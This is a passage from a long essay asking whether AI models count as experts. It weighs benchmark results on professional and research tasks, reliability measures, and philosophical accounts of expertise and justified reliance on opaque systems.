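| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Many news reports still compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the error and notes that the site's own launch coverage had made it.

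Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Strands Agents claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, against 30.16 per cent in ARC Prize's test. The higher figure comes from the vendor and deserves some caution.

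Each of Astra's scores is valid for a different purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed with that harness. The adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

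The successful system is therefore a model together with its harness. This matters for the thesis because engineers write the harness, and other people can read it. A person who read both harnesses could see that only one lets Astra keep its reasoning, and could reasonably expect a higher score with that one. This difference explains part of the success, but not how the weights turn the retained reasoning into good moves.

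With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, which counts against the idea that it won by trying everything. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Work that practitioners and clients would accept

Testing AI systems on ordinary professional work requires tasks that people have been paid to do and graders who can recognize good work. OpenAI introduced one such test, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in nine industries. In one task, the model has to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with the right microphones and speakers for each of five musicians and numbered lists of all the connections. Practitioners compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

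At the launch, CoinGeek reported, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47 per cent of these comparisons across 220 tasks, and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8 per cent. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2. Models have continued to improve since then, but the latest ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, doesn't compare them with people. It uses OpenAI's tasks and blind comparisons between pairs of models. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. On the usual formula for such ratings, that 266-point lead means Opus 5.5 would beat DeepSeek's model about 82 per cent of the time.

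The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on whole freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and 3D models of jewellery. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers, and that half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators compare the model's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good. Three evaluators vote on each project, and their agreement is 94.4 per cent.

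When the index first appeared, in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six. Scale Labs analysed failed projects and found that 45.6 per cent were of poor quality and 35.7 per cent were incomplete, with some projects having more than one fault.

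GPT-5 won or tied 38.8 per cent of the comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects to a client's standard. Both tests use real professional work and human graders, so calling a system "as good as a professional" means very little without naming the test. The results differ partly because many of the freelance projects require video or 3D files that must be consistent with one another.

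Human graders also catch things that automated ones miss. In one freelance project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model supposedly behind it was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge tuned to match human decisions about older models. The judge estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9 per cent of the projects, nearly three times the human graders' figure. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a client should accept their work.

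Models were also no less likely to succeed on freelance projects that had taken people longer, which conflicts with the assumption behind time horizons. They finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) had already found that horizons differ greatly between kinds of task. An employer can't infer from how long a job takes her staff whether a model will manage it.

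Neither test includes much of what makes a taxpayer's letter difficult. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. The woman with the café job doesn't know which facts matter, so an adviser has to work out what the task is before doing it.

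Still, the evidence supports calling the best models competent. They now do a wide range of professional tasks to a standard that practitioners accept, and they do a small but fast-growing share of whole projects. Whether this competence amounts to expertise depends on what else expertise requires.

### Research questions without an answer key

Research tests judgement more directly, because researchers have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that can use tools and carry out many steps on their own) the central questions of two papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new tabular data differ from what a model has seen before. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

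Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both of which meant rejection.

The agents handled the engineering very well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

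The agents failed mainly at deciding what was worth doing. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had tried only a few signals before concluding that there was nothing to find. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

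The agents also made poor use of good criticism. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research.

The study covers two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them less receptive to another approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain them. GPT-6 Astra came out after these runs and might do better.

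METR found a similar pattern when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that progress on some capabilities is still exponential. But when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

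A plausible reason for this is how the models are trained. Developers now improve them partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a program can check each attempt, as it can for code and mathematics. It is much harder when people take months to find out whether an idea was good, or never quite agree about it.

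### Average accuracy and reliability

Most of these scores are averages, which leave out things a user needs to know. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow distinctions from aviation and nuclear engineering to assess whether a system gives the same result when it repeats a task (consistency), still performs well when conditions change slightly (robustness) and can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability). They separately assess how much harm its failures do.

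Suppose two models each answer the same ten letters five times, and each gets 30 of its 50 replies right, an accuracy of 60 per cent. The first always gets the same six letters right and the other four wrong. The second gets each letter right three times out of five. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking the share p of successful runs for each task, calculating (2p − 1)² and averaging over the tasks. The first model scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0, and the second scores 0.04, because p is always 0.6. An official could learn which letters not to give the first model, but would have to check every reply from the second.

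Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 80 per cent. It discriminates well if its stated confidence is higher for good replies than for bad ones. The official needs both, because a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives 60 per cent confidence for every reply is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the official decide which replies to check.

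Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. They also used 26 customer-service tasks, in which the model talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the more open-ended assistant tasks.

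The models often failed at tasks that they had completed on another run, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a problem. Most models coped well when a tool failed or a database changed its format. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, though a human clerk would probably find new wording easier to handle than a failed tool.

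Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved in customer service but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. Recent models also break fewer rules, and most of their violations are not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results come from only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and Astra's two scores show how much a different harness could change the results. The poor results for consistency and rewording still give the official reason to be careful about generalising from one good reply. The same model might give worse advice to another taxpayer in the same position who described her café job differently. This problem differs from underspecification because the weights are the same every time.

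Rabanser and colleagues tested only models, so their figures don't show that people are more reliable. Human experts can be inconsistent too. The experts who judged MYCIN disagreed with one another, and when the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

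## What makes someone an expert, and whether a machine qualifies

The test results show that trained models can do a good deal of professional work competently. Some philosophers think expertise is more or less the same as superior competence. Others say an expert must also understand her subject and be able to advance it, and some sociologists say she must have learned it among other practitioners. A machine could meet one of these standards without meeting another.

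### Knowing more than most people

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between specialists who disagree. To answer this, he defined an expert as someone who has more true beliefs about a domain than most people, or fewer false ones, and can also work out answers to new questions in it. An expert must also reach some minimum level, so the best-informed person in an ignorant village isn't necessarily an expert. Goldman admitted that this minimum is hard to set. In 2018 he also described experts by their ability to help people solve problems they couldn't solve on their own.

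Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* explains why the phrase about fewer false beliefs causes trouble. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about an experimental cancer drug. An oncologist who is testing the drug has opinions on 900 of them and is wrong about 200. A newspaper reader has opinions on 50 and is wrong about 20. A herbalist who refuses to form any opinion about conventional medicine is wrong about none. The herbalist has the fewest false beliefs, but anyone who wanted to know about the drug would ask the oncologist. Croce therefore drops that phrase from the definition and keeps the one about true beliefs.

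Knowing more than most people is also a low bar. *What do experts know* points out that a student who has taken one chemistry course isn't a chemistry expert, and considers raising the bar to the top 0.01 per cent. Among eight billion people, that would allow about 800,000 chemistry experts, which seems reasonable.

It isn't obvious that a language model has beliefs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that present systems lack mental states and calls them "pseudoexperts". He suggests that philosophers should reason about them as if they were human informants when the two are similar enough. A layperson who wants help needs correct answers, whether or not true beliefs lie behind them. By that measure, a leading language model is far ahead of most people in tax, chemistry and many other subjects. Whether it also reaches Goldman's minimum depends on the standard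 used. Practitioners often rate a model's work on a single task as highly as a professional's, but even the best models still fail at most whole freelance projects.

The tax calculator is also far better than most people at its one kind of question. Yet *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people don't usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as epistemic authorities, and holds that such devices have no expertise, judgement or responsibility. A defender of Goldman could answer that the relevant domain is tax, and that the calculator can't determine whether a free meal counts as income. That seems right, though it makes expertise depend heavily on how wide a domain has to be. A perfectly readable program that answered every tax question as well as the best advisers would still meet Goldman's conditions, so whether anyone can read the program doesn't matter to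 them.

### Understanding a subject and advancing it

Croce's main objection to Goldman is a story about a ski instructor, Denny, whose brother has to pass a licensing exam in physiology. The exam consists of 100 multiple-choice questions drawn from a published list of 10,000. Denny, who has an exceptional memory, memorizes all 10,000 answers and sends his brother the right ones during the exam. He now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and he has helped someone with a problem, but he is not an expert in physiology.

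Denny lacks understanding. Croce, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, divides understanding into three parts. Breadth is the ability to fit a fact into a larger body of facts. Depth is how many facts someone holds and how many connections she sees between them. Significance is the ability to see which facts matter. A tax adviser shows this ability when she reads about the funeral, the flat and the boiler and asks when the letting began.

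Croce holds that an expert must be able to help advance her subject by answering open questions, and that even understanding the subject isn't enough for that. He imagines a distinguished scholar who can no longer take in new information after a car accident. She still understands her field better than almost anyone, but she can't add to it. Croce says an expert also needs qualities such as curiosity, creativity, thoroughness and perseverance.

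An expert doesn't need to be good at explaining things. Croce counts as an expert a chemist who makes important discoveries but avoids other people as far as her job allows. In *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, he says the skills of helping a beginner belong to an epistemic authority, who need not be an expert. A grandmother telling a child how fish breathe can be one, because her vague grasp of zoology is enough for the child.

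Croce's standard is demanding. A tax adviser might serve her clients superbly for thirty years without settling any disputed question in tax law. Croce discusses only expertise in knowing and understanding, not practical skill, so he could say that she is a practical expert. But practical expertise is what matters to a client who has to answer a letter about their taxes.

Language models resemble Denny in only some of their successes, though critics sometimes describe them as very large versions of him. He could not answer a new question from the examiners, whereas models deal with letters that nobody has sent before. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested cannot have been reciting from a list either, because the papers behind their questions were unpublished.

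Machines have also answered open questions. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with automatic checking, found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. This contributed to mathematics, but people chose the problem and wrote the program that scored each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had to choose their own line of research, gave up their ambitious ideas early. Croce would call this a lack of perseverance in a human researcher. Current systems therefore have some of the qualities he asks for, most clearly where a program can check the result.

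### Learning from other practitioners

The sociologist Harry Collins's work on expertise grew out of his study, in the early 1970s, of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. Published papers alone were not enough, and only laboratories that had been in contact with people who had already built the laser succeeded. Some of what the builders knew was tacit, and it spread through visits and conversations.

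Collins and Robert Evans, his colleague at Cardiff University, later distinguished two kinds of expertise in a field. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. Interactional expertise is fluency in the practitioners' language, which an outsider can gain by talking with them at length, without learning to do the work. After several years among plumbers, a sociologist might be able to discuss a difficult pipe joint with them but still be unable to fit one.

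Collins tested this on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and one of them answered the same set of questions about the field. Nine researchers then compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

Language models have learned the language of many trades without practising any of them, so they may look like ideal candidates for interactional expertise. Collins has long argued that this kind of fluency comes from taking part in a society, which a computer that processes text doesn't do. His objection is partly weaker now that developers train models on corrections and ratings from people, some of them specialists, as well as on existing text. But the laser builders passed on things that nobody had written down, and a model can't spend a week in someone's laboratory to learn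 such things.

Collins also argued that users of expert systems unavoidably supplied much of the competence. When MYCIN prompted a doctor to enter whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor had to know what counted as catching it there. A language model needs less of this help because it can start from the letter itself. It still can't take into account that the woman hesitated when an official asked about her sister unless somebody writes that down.

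Whether a model belongs to a community in the required sense depends on how it learned and how practitioners deal with it. People might be unable to read its weights whether or not it belongs.

### Could a person and a model be an expert together?

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, apply an account like Croce's directly to AI. They are answering scholars who infer from a system's high accuracy that it has expertise, and that people may therefore have an obligation to rely on its predictions. Their argument is short:

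1. Expertise requires a certain relation to understanding, and it requires intellectual abilities.
2. AI systems don't stand in that relation to understanding and don't display those abilities.
3. So AI systems aren't experts, however accurate they are.

*New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute at the University of Zurich, reports the conclusion that large language models can have only a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

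The argument is valid, so rejecting it means denying a premise. Goldman could deny the first. The second was easier to accept for systems that only label a scan or assign a probability to a loan application, since they have nothing to be curious about. A current agent forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises drafts, so anyone who says it displays no intellectual abilities has to explain why these don't count. One possible explanation is that the required abilities must come from a motive, such as caring about the truth, in which case more successful experiments won't settle whether the agent has them.

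*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents should be competent, open to being shown wrong, and virtuous in how they handle information. It treats all three, including virtue, as properties an AI agent can have. But it requires only virtuous *behaviour*, and Ferrario and colleagues probably want more than that from an expert.

Ferrario and colleagues think that AI has a place in expertise. They draw on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that a single process of thought can involve several people and their equipment. A ship's crew, for example, may work out the ship's position together when no one on board does the whole calculation. Croce (2019) had already argued, in *For A Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, that the requirements for being an expert can apply to groups. Ferrario and colleagues adapt his work to a person who uses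 an AI system. If the person successfully appropriates the system, meaning that she makes it properly her own, the two form a hybrid agent that can be an expert even though the system alone can't.

The official and her language model might be an example. She knows which facts people tend to leave out of their letters, and the model can compare the café job with every relevant rule in a few seconds. But if she just forwards its replies, it is hard to see what she contributes to the hybrid.

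Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe something similar but attribute the expertise to the person. They think professionals are becoming orchestrators, who guide and check work they may not be able to do themselves and are responsible for the result. One of them watched his eight-year-old daughter make a complete song in an afternoon, using ChatGPT for the lyrics and another program for the music. She learned to steer the tools and to tell when the lyrics didn't match what she meant, but she didn't become an expert composer. So a person and a machine can produce something impressive together without amounting to an expert. Rousse and Scapini also worry about how future orchestrators will develop judgement, since people used to develop it in the junior jobs that AI now seems to be eroding.

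A doctor who used MYCIN well could presumably have formed a hybrid expert with it too. She could have asked WHY at each step and rejected any rule that didn't suit her patient, and being able to read the rules would have helped her.

### Trust, explanation and responsibility

Kim (2024), in *Can AI become an Expert?*, combines parts of the other accounts. In Kim's account, an expert has substantial knowledge of a domain and can pass it on and develop it. Laypeople trust her judgement without following the reasons for it, and she belongs to a community of experts who check one another's work. Kim argues that opaque AI fails on trust, explanation and responsibility.

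Kim thinks trust is more than reliance. We want a calculator to do what we expect, but we want an expert to form a judgement. We don't feel betrayed if she recommends something we hadn't thought of, because we have a rough idea of what she is trying to do and why. Kim borrows an example from the philosopher David Danks in which a ball rolls into the road. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it. A self-driving car might treat the ball as an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed, so its passengers can't rely on their usual guesses about a driver's reasons.

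Lindsey and colleagues traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a medical case, so Kim's claim that people can't access an AI system's reasoning "in the least" is no longer true. Current models will also readily generate the statement that a child may follow a ball. Still, we have reason to be wary of our guesses about these models. For example, many have trouble with reworded instructions, which is hard to predict if we assume they think roughly as we do.

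The argument about explanation holds that experts ought to explain their knowledge to a layperson at a suitable level, and that anyone who ought to do something must be able to do it. Kim says that opaque AI can never give such explanations. Some excellent specialists are terrible at explaining, but Kim compares expertise to proficiency in English, which includes speaking even if a student reads better than she speaks. Croce's solitary chemist is a harder case for this view, because her discoveries seem to be enough to make her an expert.

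Language models now seem able to explain their knowledge to a layperson, contrary to the claim that opaque AI can't. Someone can ask one why the café meals may count as wages, request one answer for a fourteen-year-old and another for an accountant, and often get two good answers. The model can't dependably explain how it reached its conclusion. When Haiku described carrying the 1, it taught addition decently but misreported its own method. Kim's principle is about explaining knowledge to a layperson, so the lesson seems to be what matters. Many human experts also explain their subject better than they explain how they reach their own conclusions.

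Kim's point about responsibility holds up better. It covers both blame for mistakes and the duties experts have when they decide what to say. A weather forecaster who expects a hurricane may stress the worst case so that people prepare, but if she does this too often they will stop listening. A scientist can report that a virus kills 1 per cent of those it infects or that it could kill millions, and the public will react differently to each. A model can tailor its wording to an audience, but no profession can hold it to a duty to do this well.

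It's less clear that responsibility is part of being an expert rather than part of holding a job. A kidney specialist who loses her licence for fraud knows as much about kidneys as she did the day before. If responsibility is necessary, the tax calculator and MYCIN fail to qualify as experts for the same reason a language model does, even though people can read their programs.

### AlphaGo and knowing how

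Kim considers the objection that these conditions are too strict because people already treat one opaque system as an expert. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, plays the board game Go better than any human. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Within a few days it rediscovered much of what players had worked out over thousands of years and found new strategies. Professionals now study the moves such programs recommend.

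Kim replies that AlphaGo has only know-how, like a violinist or a billiards player, whereas an intellectual expert knows that certain things are true and can give reasons for them. AlphaGo gives a probability of winning for each move, but no reason why the move is good. Kim calls this the difference between probability and plausibility. A plausible account explains the facts and fits with what else we know. A doctor diagnosing a rare disease needs such an account, because the disease is improbable by definition.

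This seems a fair description of AlphaGo, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo has no expertise of any kind. We call great violinists experts for their know-how, and such know-how can sometimes be passed on. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a related chess program, and showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions of the same sort.

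Kim says the reply concerns what people can tell. As long as AlphaGo is opaque, we can only regard its knowledge as know-how, whatever it may really have. So for Kim, opacity counts against calling a machine an expert, while under the thesis about tools and experts it counts in favour. On either view, the machine's standing would change if somebody published a readable account of it. But what the grandmasters learned was something AlphaZero had already been using.

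### Five systems compared

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, is a useful comparison because it is a trained model that does one scientific job. It takes the sequence of units in a protein chain and predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape, which scientists might otherwise spend months or years finding by experiment. The chess engine in the table is IBM's Deep Blue. The column for Goldman's account uses "answers" in place of "beliefs".

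| | Better answers than most people (Goldman) | Understanding and the ability to advance the subject (Croce) | Knowledge gained among practitioners (Collins and Evans) | Can a person read its success off the program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | Yes, for one kind of sum | No | No | Yes |
| MYCIN | Yes, for a few kinds of infection | No | No, though doctors supplied its rules | Partly, since the rules often leave out the reasons |
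| Deep Blue | Yes, for chess moves | No | No | Roughly, but not move by move |
| AlphaFold | Yes, for protein shapes | No, though its answers help people who have both | No | No |
| Language-model assistant | Yes, in many subjects, but unevenly | Disputed | Doubtful, since it learned mainly from what practitioners wrote | No |

The tax calculator and AlphaFold have the same status under all three accounts, although they are at opposite ends of the last column. AlphaFold's task is far harder and its success can't be read off its code, but neither fact means that it understands biology or has colleagues to learn from. Someone who wants to call AlphaFold an expert and the calculator a tool can point to the difficulty or importance of the questions, but the unreadability of AlphaFold's weights doesn't support the distinction.

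Readability doesn't matter on Goldman's account, because only the quality of the answers counts. The other two accounts require something more of a machine, and being unreadable doesn't provide it. The entries for the language model are uncertain because people disagree about what it understands and whether training resembles joining a community. They would still disagree if its code were as short and clear as the calculator's.

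### Cases nobody foresaw

There is a better argument for some connection between expertise and success that cannot be read off a program. Kim lists adaptive expertise, the ability to cope with new circumstances, among the things every expert needs. Psychologists contrast it with routine expertise, which is great efficiency at a familiar procedure. An abacus master might add long columns of figures very quickly but not know how to approach a different kind of problem. If we most value adaptive expertise in an adviser, and if written rules cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw, then a system that copes with unforeseen cases will usually succeed in ways that nobody wrote into its program.

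The argument depends on distinguishing a new instance from a new kind of case. The tax calculator handles incomes no one has entered before, and Deep Blue handled positions that had never occurred in any game, but their programmers had foreseen these kinds of case and written general rules for them. When John McCarthy told MYCIN about a male patient's amniotic fluid, that was a new kind of case, and the program continued without flagging the impossibility. The woman's letter is closer to a new kind of case than to a new instance of a familiar one.

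Language models do much better here than any rule-based program has. An official can paste in a law that parliament passed this morning and ask how it affects the boiler. The model may well give a sensible answer, even though its weights were fixed before the law existed, whereas someone would have to rewrite the calculator to handle the new law.

Readable programs tend to be limited to a list of foreseen cases, but some are more flexible. In 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent run the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for a short time. Engineers had written a model of how the spacecraft's parts worked, and the program used it to diagnose simulated faults and plan around them, so it didn't need a separate rule for every combination of failures. People could read the model, and it gave the program some of the flexibility that MYCIN lacked. The domain was small, however, and nobody has written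 anything comparable for taxpayers' letters.

Unforeseen cases are also where trained models are least dependable. D'Amour and colleagues trained image networks from different seeds, and the networks disagreed far more often about objects in unusual settings than about ordinary photographs. A further problem with large language models is that their training data may have included something very similar to a case that is new to the official.

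Coping with new kinds of case is evidence of expertise, and written rules have seldom managed it. But an official can't infer that a system copes with new kinds of case from the fact that she can't read its weights. To find out, she would have to make up letters unlike any in her files, word each one in several ways, and ask experienced advisers to judge the replies.

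## Relying on a system as an instrument, as an expert or as neither

Even if the official's model does well on the unusual letters she makes up to test it, she still has to decide whether to send out replies that nobody has checked. Whether the model counts as an expert doesn't settle this, because people sensibly rely on thermometers, which aren't experts, and doubt some people who are. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, the large neural networks behind most current AI, but not for the reasons that justify relying on an instrument or an expert.

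The problem arises only when people take the model's output as a claim about the world and can't check it. If they can verify the output independently, Duede says, the model's opacity doesn't matter. For example, if a network proposes that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers.

Proof assistants such as Lean extend this kind of checking to long mathematical arguments. A user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by one of a few permitted rules. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof depended on long computer calculations, and after years of checking, the referees were only 99 per cent certain of it. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade rewriting it for proof assistants,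 and finished in 2014.

The kernel would accept the same steps from a professor, a student or a language model. A reader has to trust the kernel, which specialists can read, and the formal statement of the theorem. The statement can still be wrong, as Smith's specification for A and B was. Someone might want to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but define a prime as any odd number. The kernel would then accept a correct proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, which is trivial.

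A kernel can't check a reply about café meals, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes such a reply good.

### A Geiger counter, a simulation and a colleague

A Geiger counter contains gas with an electric field across it. When radiation knocks an electron loose from the gas, that electron frees others, which free still more, until there is enough charge to measure. According to Duede, people are justified in relying on the counter because they have good reason to think a physical process connects its readings to radiation. They don't have to understand the process. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone knew about pH, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could properly explain how the lenses worked.

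Duede argues that the physical hardware running a neural network only carries out a mathematical function, which someone with enough time could calculate by hand. The output comes from the learned function, not from a direct causal connection between the model and the world.

Computer simulations are a closer comparison, because people rely on them for the procedure they carry out. Suppose a substance decays at a rate equal to the amount left, so that about 0.368 of it remains after one unit of time. A simple program divides that time into steps and treats the rate as constant within each one. With two steps of 0.5, each step halves the amount, giving 0.25. Steps of 0.25 give 0.316, and steps of 0.125 give 0.344. The error roughly halves each time the step size is halved, and mathematicians can prove that this pattern continues. A scientist can therefore work out how far off the answer might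 be even when the program takes a million steps, too many to inspect.

We know what arithmetic a trained network does, but Duede points out that we don't know which principles the arithmetic implements or when they stop applying. In 2022 he saw no good reason to believe that networks contain high-level rules people could understand. The following year, Nanda and colleagues found such a rule in their small network for modular addition. By Duede's standard, people can now rely on that network much as they rely on a simulation, because trigonometry explains why its method works, but nobody can yet say the same of a commercial language model.

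Relying on an expert is justified by the reasons behind the expert's claim. Suppose a physicist can't follow a mathematician's proof of a theorem. She can still believe the theorem because the mathematician is well regarded and other specialists have reviewed the proof. But reputation and review are only indirect evidence that a good proof exists. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them, so a chain that leads to the network doesn't end with such a person.

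This argument suits a network that labels images better than it suits a language model. A language model's reply to the taxpayer may cite a rule that the official can check without knowing how the model reached its advice, just as the physicist needs to know that the mathematician's proof is sound but not how she found it. When the reply contains a complete argument that the official can check, the chain can end with her. Checking is harder when the model weighs a dozen facts and concludes that the café arrangement looks more like employment than family help, because the official may find every fact correct and still not know whether the model weighed them well.

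### How far a test record goes

People could also rely on a model because it has worked so far. Duede denies that this is enough reason. The record of deep learning in general is weak evidence, since nobody has counted all the failed attempts to train a good model. A particular model's test score is better evidence, but engineers usually test on the same kind of data they trained on. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly equal scores can behave differently on other kinds of data. In many fields, strange cases are more common than they would be under a bell curve, so even a large test set may miss many of them. Because the model is opaque, nobody can inspect it to see where it will fail.

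Reliabilists disagree. In 1979 Goldman argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so people can trust their memories without knowing any neuroscience. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes how Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to opaque computer simulations, arguing that scientists may rely on a simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from checks of the code, comparisons with the world, tests of whether small changes upset the results, the history of similar simulations, and the knowledge of experts. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, similarly argues that a sound inductive basis can justify trust in AI systems that nobody can explain.

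There are precedents for relying on something inscrutable. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which depend on large numbers of random draws, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice. Duede could answer that people at least understood the equations and the method. Sniffer dogs are a better precedent, because nobody can say exactly what a dog is responding to and the dog can't give reasons. In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that a dog's good performance in a certification or training programme can be enough for police to act on its alert, unless there is conflicting evidence.

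Dogs also illustrate Duede's worry. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, asked 18 handlers to search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that red paper marked a target scent in some of the rooms. The handlers reported alerts in most searches, and especially often at the paper. A dog's certificate may therefore be weaker evidence of its reliability when its handler already suspects something.

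Duede's objection is strongest against a test that uses more of the same data. The official can instead test the exact model she will use on the letters her office receives. Suppose she picks 300 letters at random, has experienced advisers check the replies, and finds no serious errors. If the true rate were 1 per cent, she would find none only about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. She therefore has fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. It doesn't matter that another copy with a different random seed might have done worse, since she won't be using that copy.

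But if one reply in 1,000 is disastrous, she will probably find none among 300 letters, since 0.999^300 is about 0.74. To get equally good evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 checked replies without a disaster. She would also have to start again if the developer replaced the model, and she can't tell from the record whether next year's letters will be like this year's. So a test record can justify relying on an opaque system for some purposes, but how long the record must be depends on how rare and how serious the errors are.

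The contrast with physical instruments seems weaker than Duede suggests. He writes that mercury always expands at the same rate when heated, but a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer set to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ by several degrees in between. Each behaves regularly, and scientists had to compare them carefully to decide which to believe. When Galileo demonstrated his telescope in Bologna in 1610, Martin Horky, who attended, complained to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on earth but was deceptive when pointed at the heavens. Horky was wrong about the heavens, but right that success on distant towers didn't prove the telescope would work on Jupiter.

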